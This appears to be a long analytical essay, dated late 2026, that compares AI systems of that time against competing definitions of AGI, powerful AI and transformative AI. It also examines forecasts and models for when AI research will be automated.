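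Powerful AI may also arrive before ordinary AI has had time to transform the economy. Suppose AI matches ordinary workers in 2028 and outperforms Nobel laureates in 2031, but companies need until 2045 to reorganise around it. Ordinary AI might have transformed the economy by itself, but powerful AI would have been available for the last 14 years of the transformation, and nobody could say for certain which had caused it. Ordinary AI would transform the world first only if adoption were fast or AI progress were slow.

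If AI stopped improving at the level of an ordinary worker, for example because of a ban on more capable systems, companies could still spend the next 30 years making it cheaper, putting it into better robots and building factories around it. That could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, even if the best scientists were still human.

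## How the AI systems of late 2026 fit each definition

In some parts of mathematics, the best researcher may already be an AI. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof also settles two other central conjectures in analysis. OpenAI published it, along with a computer-checked version, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

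The same month, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis, which held that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). People may therefore have been able to find the argument without AI.

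AI still fails at most ordinary freelance projects. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for two slightly older models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

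An AI exactly as good as the professionals would win half the time if there were no ties, so 41.3 percent could be close to parity. But the same score could come from an AI that does four projects in ten very well and the rest badly, and a freelancer that unreliable would soon lose their clients.

Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks drawn from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, require the AI to gather context and use tools (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that in a later round, which included both of those newer models, no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

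### How long a task AI can complete

METR measures AI by its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the researchers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit a curve that predicts each AI's chance of success from that time. If a task takes a person *t* hours, the curve has the form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

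Here *h* is the time horizon, the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time, and *β* measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. A model with a 27-hour horizon fails at half of the tasks of that length, and it may take much less than 27 hours to finish one.

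ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the new figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The pace of improvement is more certain, since the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

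Equal steps on METR's chart aren't equally hard, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

AI does worse when a computer can't check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, and warns that this speedup may not extend to work that is harder to check.

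Ordinary work inside AI companies is also much harder for AI than METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares estimates based on METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google. From the chart, he calculates that the best AI in September 2026 should have succeeded at 26.7-hour tasks 80 percent of the time. His central estimate for OpenAI's internal work is about 12 minutes, 133 times shorter, and his estimate for Google's is about 9 minutes, 177 times shorter. Comparing each company's models with METR-based estimates for the same models reduces the gap to 33 times for OpenAI and 41 times for Google.

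OpenAI's agents nevertheless complete 46 percent of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They also fail at one short task in five. Together with the 12-minute figure, this suggests that their success rate falls only slowly as tasks get longer. The length of a real task seems to be a poor guide to whether AI can do it. A short task may depend on something that nobody wrote down, and a long one may consist of simple steps. Naam also considers the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. He has little comparable data from Anthropic, whose models may be ahead.

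### Powerful AI, clause by clause

**Intelligence: partly met.** Proving unsolved theorems was one of Amodei's own examples, and AI has now proved some that mathematicians had wanted for decades. Anthropic's new models also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. But "most" of the five fields Amodei lists would be at least three, and the evidence in the others is weaker:

- Programming: Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on coding and optimisation. Those people were not the best programmers in the world, and OpenAI's agents still fail at most complex coding tasks in inference.
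- Engineering: Anthropic's models designed three working electronic devices from scratch, which is impressive, but many human engineers could do the same.
- Writing: Epoch AI's tasks include drafting short research articles. It is hard to put AI on a level with Nobel laureates in literature when it can't yet meet an ordinary employer's standard across such tasks.
- Biology: the evidence is too thin for a verdict.

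Biology is also difficult to judge from outside. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong biology safeguards to prevent misuse, and biomedical researchers have to apply for access to Mythos. A test of Fable could therefore make the model look worse at biology than it is. Neither excellent answers to biology questions nor mathematical proofs would show that the model could run a laboratory. Showing that would take a record of experiments that AI had planned, corrected and learned from over months.

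Today's agents partly meet Amodei's interface requirement. They can read, look at images, browse the internet and operate programs, so they largely qualify if he meant only that a system must have these interfaces. If he meant that it must use all of them better than the most capable humans, Epoch AI's results show that today's agents don't qualify.

The systems of late 2026 partly meet the standard for **long autonomous work**. A horizon of 27 hours means that they succeed at about half of the tasks that would take a person that long, which is more than three working days. Anthropic's models also took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. This satisfies "hours" and arguably "days". But Amodei compares the system to a smart employee, who would be expected to complete more than half of all three-day assignments.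 On messier work, the agents are further from the standard.

**The AI systems of late 2026 partly meet the requirement to control equipment.** AI can operate software, and some laboratory machines run entirely on software. Anthropic also reports substantial progress on robotics evaluations. Neither fact shows how well AI would cope if a sample leaked or a machine jammed, so this verdict depends on how much competence "control" implies.

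**The criterion for copies and speed can't be decided as worded.** There is probably enough hardware to run millions of copies of today's models, but their speed is harder to assess. Fable 5.2 produces text up to 30 percent faster than its predecessor, and an optional fast mode, at twice the price, makes it up to 2.5 times faster still. These figures measure writing speed, not how long AI takes to complete a task. AI may be thousands of times as fast as a person at finding a proof that people had sought for decades, but it has no meaningful speed on a task it never completes.

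The AI systems of late 2026 partly meet the **collaboration** criterion. OpenAI's researchers often run several agents at once, which shows that copies can work independently. This is weaker evidence that a million copies could organise themselves to design an aircraft.

Powerful AI has not arrived, mainly because today's models don't meet its requirements for breadth and for reliable work over long periods. They also don't meet Anthropic's shorter 2025 version, which drops the clause about copies and speed, the one they would have met most easily.

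### The main definitions of AGI

| Definition | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGI (OpenAI) | Undecidable as worded | "Humans" and "most economically valuable work" have several meanings |
| Competent AGI (Morris and colleagues) | Probably unmet, but close | AI matches the professional on 41.3 percent of freelance projects |
| AGI (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Probably unmet | It requires full marks for long-term memory, and the last model they scored got none for storing memories |
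| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Unmet | AI can't do 90 percent of the tasks in every desk job at the 90th percentile |
| High-level machine intelligence and full automation of labor (Grace and colleagues) | Unmet | Both include all physical work |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Unmet | AI falls short of an ordinary employee at Epoch AI, let alone top experts in nearly every job |

AI clearly hasn't met OpenAI's definition if it includes physical work, because robots can't yet outperform nurses, builders and cooks. If the definition covers only work at a computer and compares AI with the median worker, whether AI meets it is about as close a call as it is for Competent AGI.

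The Remote Labor Index can't settle the matter, even though AI scores below half on it. The index may overstate how well AI would do in salaried jobs, because it tests freelance projects, which a client can hand to a stranger with a written brief. Salaried employees spend much of their time on work that is harder to hand over, such as finding out what a colleague actually wants. The index may also understate AI's ability, because it counts a narrow loss to the professional as a failure even if the AI's work would have satisfied the client.

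Cost is rarely the obstacle. Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million tokens of output. GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens for a software task that takes a person eight hours. If Fable needs about as many, its output for the same task would cost between $32 and $320, plus the cost of the text it reads. A worker paid $50 an hour would cost $400. Some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen, but that pays for many agents working at once, not for replacing one person.

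### AI research and the rest of science

AI has greatly accelerated AI research, at least at Anthropic. The main public evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR extensive access to its internal data for the assessment. METR estimates that Anthropic's AI is improving about twice as fast as it used to. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and that it guesses AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

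Outsiders can't fully check these estimates, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The public estimate relies on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump in otherwise ordinary progress. The acceleration becomes clear when unreleased models are included.

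If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. AI improves through better methods and through more computing power for training. If the computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labor and experiments, and she assumes that the two matter about equally:

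speed of finding methods = √(labor × computing power for experiments)

If computing power for experiments stays the same, labor therefore has to increase four to nine times (the square of two to three). The easiest improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra guesses that the figure is now about ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. The two figures are close, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and Cotra's result depends heavily on her assumption about experiments.

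METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides more direct evidence, though on a much smaller question. Researchers randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. The people with Fable 5 needed only about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot with a single task, which a computer can score by timing the script, but it suggests that newer models help considerably more than older ones.

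None of these numbers measures what AI could do without people. Lifland and colleagues estimate from METR's report that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast. A company that makes 100 units of progress a year with people and AI would then make about 59 with people alone. AI would reach Cotra's parity if it could make more than 59 units alone, and her version of full automation if it could make more than 75. The number it could actually make alone is not public, and perhaps nobody has measured it.

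Whether AI could run a whole company's research probably depends on how well it chooses research directions. When Lifland and colleagues fit their model to METR's estimate, it typically implies that by September 2026 AI had about as much research taste as a median researcher. That is an inference from the overall pace of progress. METR tested a similar ability more directly by having AI design evaluations, and the designs were useless. The test covered only one kind of research design, but it is a reason to doubt that AI could run all of a company's research.

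AI has therefore almost certainly not fully automated AI research. Public evidence is not enough to tell whether it has reached parity or the Automated Coder milestone, though it might already have reached the latter at Anthropic if the staff's estimates are roughly right. OpenAI has reached its goal of building an AI research intern, but it still considers humans "central to AI development".

The systems don't meet the definition of PASTA either, because people still do most laboratory work by hand and choose many of the research questions. Mathematics comes closest, since it needs no laboratory and a computer can check the proofs. Even there, PASTA would have to decide which problems are worth solving as well as find the proofs.

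### Both readings of transformative AI

The AI systems of late 2026 are not transformative if the definition requires AI to have already changed the world. The world economy still grows by only 2 to 3 percent a year, about a tenth of what Cotra's definition requires. A tenfold acceleration would be obvious even without careful statistics, because the world would be producing about a fifth more every year. Hong and colleagues describe a "productivity paradox", in which AI beats people on more and more benchmarks while its economic impact grows more slowly.

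If transformative AI only has to be capable of such a change, today's systems probably still fall short, though this is less certain. Their effect so far could greatly understate what they can do, because adoption has been slow. But even if every firm adopted them tomorrow, people would still do most physical work, and the systems would need help with much of the office work. The infinitely productive AI in Jones and Tonetti's estimate might still add less than 20 percent to output, and today's AI is far less productive than that. New inventions could make the effect larger.

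Current systems may meet some weaker definitions of transformative AI. AI has changed programming so much that the change would be very hard to reverse, which could make it narrowly transformative in Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's sense. It might also have made a much larger transformation inevitable, which was Muehlhauser's third possibility, but nobody can establish that yet.

### Whether AGI is already here

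Around the end of 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that AGI had more or less arrived with Claude Opus 4.5, which he thought met at least OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She pointed out that the model couldn't do some useful cognitive work that people can, such as running a profitable vending machine. She also thought it lagged behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory, and doubted that better prompts or software around the model would fix this.

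But she cared less about the label than about what would happen next. She thought AI had become "pretty general and pretty intelligent", and she wasn't going to argue much with someone who called that AGI. She also thought it more likely than not that within ten years AI could survive and grow without any humans, and she bet that many people who believed AGI had already arrived would find that idea crazy. So someone who says AGI is here may expect much less from AI than someone who says it isn't.

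The case that current AI systems are AGI is much stronger than it was in January. Nvidia's Jensen Huang announced in September that AGI had arrived, but did not define it. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defines it as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. He concludes that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets this definition and calls it Jagged AGI. He writes that its weaknesses are harder to describe now that they are no longer mainly simple errors or made-up facts. He acknowledges that his definition leaves out most actual jobs, because using a computer is only one part of them.

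Comparing Fable 5.2 with one person gives an even stronger argument for AGI. An architect who attempted every project in the Remote Labor Index would probably fail at nearly all of those outside architecture. No individual could match professionals on 41 percent of projects from such different trades and also help to prove a theorem. AI has general intelligence if that means a wider range of abilities than any one human has.

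The best reply is that employers hire specialists rather than one person to do every job. An architect or an accountant can be relied on to do nearly all of their job and to learn the rest. Epoch AI's tests suggest that today's models can't yet replace such people, even at an organisation whose staff know AI well.

Both sides can accept all of these results, so this part of the dispute is about definitions, and more benchmarks won't resolve it. They disagree about whether to compare AI with one person or with a specialist in each field, whether physical work counts, and whether great strengths can make up for basic weaknesses.

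Other parts of the dispute are about facts. One question is whether AI's skill at checkable tasks carries over to work that depends on judgment. If it does, AI's remaining weaknesses may soon disappear. If it doesn't, AI could go on proving famous conjectures for years without being able to run a small shop. Another question is why AI fails at ordinary work. An employer can fix failures caused by a missing password or an unclear brief, but an agent that can't learn from last week's mistakes needs a better model. A company could test this by giving an AI agent and a new employee the same job, documents and access for three months, and comparing how much each improved.

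## Where forecasts of the milestones should diverge

Most of these milestones still lie in the future, so people have to forecast them, and the relations between the definitions rule out some combinations of forecasts. If milestone A strictly implies milestone B, every future in which A has arrived by some date is also a future in which B has. So for every date *t*:

P(A by *t*) ≤ P(B by *t*)

If milestone A implies milestone B, A can't be more likely than B by any given date, so A's median can't be earlier than B's. For example, powerful AI strictly implies TED-AI if we read Amodei's definition literally. Someone who gives powerful AI a 40 percent chance by 2030 must then give TED-AI at least 40 percent by 2030. They could also give it 90 percent, because the rule doesn't limit how far apart the two probabilities can be.

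Forecasters can appear to break the rule without noticing. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo's median was November 2028 for TED-AI but December 2028 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. AI that matches top experts at virtually every cognitive task should be able to do AI research, so the order looks backwards. That order is still possible, because the Superhuman AI Researcher may use only a small share of a company's computing power, and a TED-AI that needs more could arrive first. But the medians are only a month apart, so Kokotajlo may simply have adjusted the two forecasts separately.

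### A worked conditional forecast

With conditional implication, a forecaster also needs to estimate how likely one milestone is to lead to the other. Suppose she gives automated AI research a 50 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2029. If it does, she gives powerful AI a 60 percent chance by the end of 2031. If it doesn't, she gives powerful AI only 10 percent. Her total for powerful AI by the end of 2031 is:

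(0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.35

So her median for automated AI research is the end of 2029, but her median for powerful AI is some time after 2031. Another forecaster could agree with her about automated AI research and disagree about what follows. His total probability of powerful AI by 2031 would be 50 percent if he thought automated AI research had a 90 percent chance of leading to it by then, and 15 percent if he thought the chance was 20 percent.

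The calculation also implies that she should cut her forecast for powerful AI from 35 percent to 10 percent if 2029 ends without automated AI research, and raise it to 60 percent if that research arrives by then.

A forecaster can't find the median time between automated AI research and powerful AI by subtracting one median forecast from the other. Suppose automated AI research is one, two or six years away, with equal probability, and powerful AI then takes another one, two or six. The nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 12 years. The median forecast is two years for automated AI research and seven for powerful AI, a difference of five years, but the median time between them is only two. The forecast for powerful AI has a later median because the total is at least seven years if either step takes six, which happens in five of the nine cases.

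In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt's median date for TED-AI is about three and a half years after his median date for parity in AI research. But if parity arrives before 2035, he expects TED-AI to follow in about 1.75 years, partly because early parity would be a sign of fast progress.

### What widens and narrows the gaps

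How fast AI improves itself matters most for the gap between automated coding and superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's model includes a parameter for how quickly AI gets better at research taste, which Kokotajlo set at 3.0 and Eli Lifland at 2.1. In an explanation of their differences for the project, Lifland writes that using his value in Kokotajlo's version lengthens the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

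Brendan Halstead, another forecaster at the AI Futures Project, limits how short or long the model's gap from the Automated Coder to TED-AI can be. In a quarter of his simulations, he sets a minimum of six months, because real research has more steps than a model includes. In three quarters, he sets a maximum of two, five or ten years, because AI would speed up hardware development too.

The gap between TED-AI and powerful AI depends partly on computing power, because powerful AI needs millions of fast copies. If the hardware that trained a TED-AI can run 500,000 copies of it at human speed, a million copies at ten times human speed would do 20 times as much work and might need 20 times the computing power. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes that computing power for AI grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029. At that rate, a 20-fold increase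 takes about three years. But the model assumes that growth eventually slows to 1.25-fold a year, at which point the same increase would take more than 13 years. More efficient models would shorten both periods.

Forecasts for the Automated Coder could diverge from those for almost every other milestone because AI is weaker outside coding. In early 2026 Greenblatt gave AI agents two huge software projects whose results were easy to check, and they did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. On a hard AI research task, they made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress. They were bad at finding good ideas and spent most of their time on small adjustments.

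These were informal tests of models that are now old. By August, Halstead had seen unpublished results in which Claude Opus 5 matched "expert humans" at research taste. But those tests also used checkable tasks, so they are weak evidence about work that is hard to score.

The gap between the remote-work milestones and definitions that include physical work depends on robots and on how fast software improves. If AI goes from coding to TED-AI in a year, there will be little time to build robots, and physical work will lag. If it takes a decade, robots could improve in the meantime, and AI might run most mines and factories before it matches top experts. Greenblatt's medians fit the slower case, with parity in the physical work behind AI, and in winning wars, in late 2034, at about the same time as TED-AI.

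Adoption mainly affects the gap between capability and transformation. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* argues that AGI could shorten this gap by organising its own adoption, since a company wouldn't need to hire specialists to install it. Regulation is the main argument for a longer gap, and it accounts for much of the probability the essay puts on a gap of more than three years.

Regulation could also delay the capabilities themselves, and some forecasts deliberately leave this out. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI progressed as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60 percent chance by 2027 on that assumption. If there is a 30 percent chance that governments or companies slow AI down enough to prevent it by then, the overall chance is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The forecaster can therefore consider the milestone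 likely without a slowdown and still think it probably won't happen by 2027.

### Two forecasters who agree about coding

These invented medians show how two people could agree on the date of the Automated Coder and on almost nothing after it.

| Milestone | Expects fast self-improvement | Expects bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | 2028 | 2028 |
| Automated AI research | 2029 | 2032 |
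| TED-AI | 2029 | 2037 |
| Powerful AI | 2030 | 2041 |
| High-level machine intelligence | 2033 | 2043 |
| World growth of 20 percent a year | 2035 | After 2100 |

Someone who expects fast self-improvement should forecast that automated AI research, TED-AI and powerful AI will arrive close together. On this view, once AI can do the research, it quickly fixes its own weaknesses and makes better use of the hardware. Which of these milestones people call AGI then matters little. The longest delays come afterwards, while companies build robots and factories.

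Someone who expects bottlenecks should spread the same milestones over nearly a decade, because judgment improves slowly and growth in computing power fades. But they should put powerful AI and high-level machine intelligence fairly close together, since robots will have had time to catch up. They might also expect economic growth never to reach 20 percent, if a few essential tasks always need people.

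The two forecasters would seem to agree if an interviewer asked them only about coding, but would seem to disagree by three to eleven years if asked about "AGI", depending on the definition.

### Anthropic's forecast and Greenblatt's doubts

Amodei's forecasts have varied more in confidence than in date. In an October 2024 essay, he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027. But in its blog post about that submission, the company wrote that "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research points out that the post attributed this expectation to Amodei's essay, in which he had said only that powerful AI could come that early.

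The submission also contained a firm prediction that "powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", meaning before late January 2029. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said in September 2025 that the company still expected something like powerful AI by early 2027. In January 2026 Amodei thought it might be one or two years away.

By May 2026 Clark was discussing a different milestone, giving a better than 60 percent chance that AI could do fully autonomous research and development by the end of 2028, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). Backlist's *Jack Clark’s case for AI automating AI research by 2028* (2026) quotes his definition, that a leading model can "autonomously train a successor version of itself".

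This is hard to reconcile with a confident forecast for early 2027. Powerful AI would almost certainly be able to do AI research, so someone who gave it a 50 percent chance by early 2027 would have to give automated AI research about the same chance by then. If Clark's figure was close to 60 percent, that would leave only about ten percentage points for the following year and a half or more, even though the milestone should be getting closer. It seems more likely that Clark had moved his dates back, or that "we expect" had never meant a 50 percent chance.

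In November 2025 Greenblatt put the probability of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6 percent. He thought AI at least that capable was plausible within five years and more likely than not within ten. He doubted Anthropic's forecast mainly because it required progress far above the trend. METR's trend at the time pointed to a time horizon of about 16 hours at the end of 2026. He estimated that for powerful AI to arrive by March 2027, AI would have to succeed by September 2026 at most engineering tasks that take people many months.

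The evidence since then is mixed. METR's figure of up to 27 hours is above his extrapolation, although it comes from a new set of tasks. But OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, far below what his timeline for Anthropic required. In that timeline, research engineers would be working five times as fast by September, and Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. Either the staff overestimate it, or AI can greatly speed people up while still needing their help with short tasks.

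Greenblatt also stated in advance what would change his forecast. If AI was making research engineers three times as fast by June 2026, and usually completing tasks several weeks long, he would give powerful AI a 15 percent chance of arriving by early 2027 and a 50 percent chance by the start of 2031. Estimates disagree on whether this happened. An internal Anthropic survey in April put the speed-up in coding at 4 times, according to the AI Futures Project, but Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research labor as a whole was 1.7 times.

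His April 2026 median for parity in AI research was early 2031, and the gap he stated between parity and TED-AI puts his median for TED-AI around the second half of 2034. He gave parity a 30 percent chance by the end of 2028 and full automation a 26 percent chance. He defined full automation as the point where removing people would slow the work by only about 5 percent. These forecasts allow for ordinary regulation but mostly not for aggressive attempts to slow AI down.

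Ajeya Cotra's medians were somewhat earlier, according to Redwood Research. She expected parity in AI research in early 2030 and parity in AI production, which includes chips and power plants, in mid 2032. Her rough guess was that supremacy in AI research would come within a year of parity, or by about early 2031.

### Models of automated AI research

METR's model, which its researcher Thomas Kwa built in about 15 hours, gives a median of 2032 for the automation of more than 99 percent of AI research. In the model, AI does a share *f* of the tasks, and people concentrate on the rest, which makes their labor go further by a factor of:

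1 / (1 − *f*)

Kwa assumes that *f* was between 25 and 50 percent in January 2026, which would mean AI was making human labor 1.3 to 2 times as productive. At 99 percent, labor would be 100 times as productive. *f* grows along an S-shaped curve as AI becomes more efficient and gets more computing power. Going from 50 to 73 percent requires a combined increase in efficiency and computing power of between 4.5-fold and 67-fold. That range is one of the main reasons the date is uncertain.

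In Kwa's model, "99 percent automation" still leaves research dependent on people, because the model assumes that every task is necessary and that AI never learns to do all of them. Research would stop completely if the people left, so AI at this level would not reach even Cotra's adequacy threshold, although it would make researchers enormously productive. Kwa chose these assumptions to be conservative. He still thinks that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

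He built his eight-parameter model partly because the AI Futures Project's model, with 33 parameters, is so complicated. Changing one assumption about how time horizons grow could move its forecast for the Automated Coder milestone from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026 he described its fast scenarios as reaching superintelligence by about mid-2031.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved later and then earlier. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a world with superhuman AI in 2027. They considered that the most likely single year, but their medians were somewhat later. In December 2025 the project's new model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one had. By April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid 2030.

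In August the project added a simpler method, which extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo estimated that coders were working twice as fast with AI. He assumed that the extra speed, which is the speed-up minus one, doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder arrives when the speed-up reaches 20. The extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028. If the extra speed doubled every three and a half months, as a corrected version of Anthropic's staff surveys suggested, it would arrive in November 2027.

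Extrapolations of time horizons and of AI companies' revenue gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found striking. This is some evidence that the dates are robust, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have subconsciously favored numbers that confirmed their views.

In August, Kokotajlo's median forecast for TED-AI was November 2028, and he gave a 23 percent chance that it would arrive by the end of 2027. Rodriguez and Cox report from an interview that he expected full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, in line with his date for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

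In November 2026, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, with a central estimate that scores on a combined benchmark had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

All the forecasters behind the new update by Lifland and colleagues expected the Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave TED-AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. Their simple extrapolations mostly put the Superhuman AI Researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When they kept only the simulations from their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027.

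That last date is less reliable than the others. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4 percent chance to so much acceleration by November. When a model gives such a low probability to what happened, the few simulations that matched it are an unreliable guide to what happens next. The simple extrapolations avoid this problem, but they still depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic reports about its own work. If the true increase were near the bottom of METR's range, the case for 2027 would be much weaker.

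Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but gives the Superhuman AI Researcher a somewhat less than 50 percent chance of arriving in 2027. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He thinks people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because AI companies had already been describing this acceleration. He reports that Dwarkesh Patel, who had doubted that AI's coding skill would carry over to other work, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

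Reaching a milestone and announcing it should be forecast separately. In October 2026 FutureSearch gave a 31 percent chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing its own danger threshold for AI research before the end of 2027. The probability that the company reaches that level of capability by then should be higher, because it could take months to test for it.

### Panels, prediction sites and the 2023 survey

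Larger groups of forecasters expect AGI much later. The superforecasters' median date of 2047 assumes that AGI arrives by 2100, which the median panelist considered 80 percent likely. Half of 80 percent is 40, so the panel in effect gave AGI only about a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2047. Its median date would be later if it did not assume arrival by 2100.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts and superforecasters how large AI's impact would be by 2040. Both groups expected a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. They answered months before METR's report on Anthropic, so the panel's dates may already be outdated.

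According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a site that combines many people's predictions, was February 2033 in early September 2026. Metaculus has several AGI questions, and the reader didn't specify which one. The best-known requires a system that can assemble a model car, among other tests, so its date depends partly on robots, and an AI that did impressive remote work but couldn't assemble the car would fail.

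The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest. Assuming that science continued without major disruption, the surveyed researchers' combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence a 10 percent chance by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. It gave full automation of labor a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116. If an occupation is only a set of tasks, these forecasts are inconsistent, because machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so full automation should be at least as likely as high-level machine intelligence by any given date.

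The median for high-level machine intelligence had been 2060 in the previous survey, a year earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. The 13-year change shows how quickly researchers' forecasts could move even before AI agents became useful.

The wording of the question made an even larger difference. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned people to name either a year or a probability, and those who named a probability put high-level machine intelligence 17 years later. If everyone had a settled forecast in mind, the two questions would have produced the same curve.

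Nobody knows exactly why the wording of the question moves the forecast by 17 years. Perhaps someone who has to name a year starts by imagining that the milestone will arrive and then looks for a plausible date, while someone who has to give a probability for a nearby year may start by doubting it. In either case, the gap comes from the wording and not from the milestone or from different information. The combined date of 2047 is a compromise between the two groups, at about 2040 and 2057, so comparing it with a forecast from someone who was asked only for a year would be misleading.

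### How much of the gap is real disagreement

The table gives the main recent forecasts. Dates are medians unless it states otherwise.

| Made | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI | Expected in late 2026 or early 2027 | None stated |
| November 2025 | Greenblatt | Powerful AI | 6 percent by early 2027 | None stated |
| February 2026 | METR | 99 percent automation of AI research | 2032 | No deliberate slowdown |
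| By April 2026 | Cotra | Parity in AI research | Early 2030 | None stated |
| By April 2026 | Cotra | Parity in AI production | Mid 2032 | None stated |
| April 2026 | Greenblatt | Parity in AI research | Early 2031 | Ordinary regulation only |
| April 2026 | Greenblatt | Parity in AI production and war | Late 2034 | Ordinary regulation only |
| May 2026 | Clark | Automated AI research | Over 60 percent by the end of 2028 | None stated |
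| Mid 2026 | Superforecasters | AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
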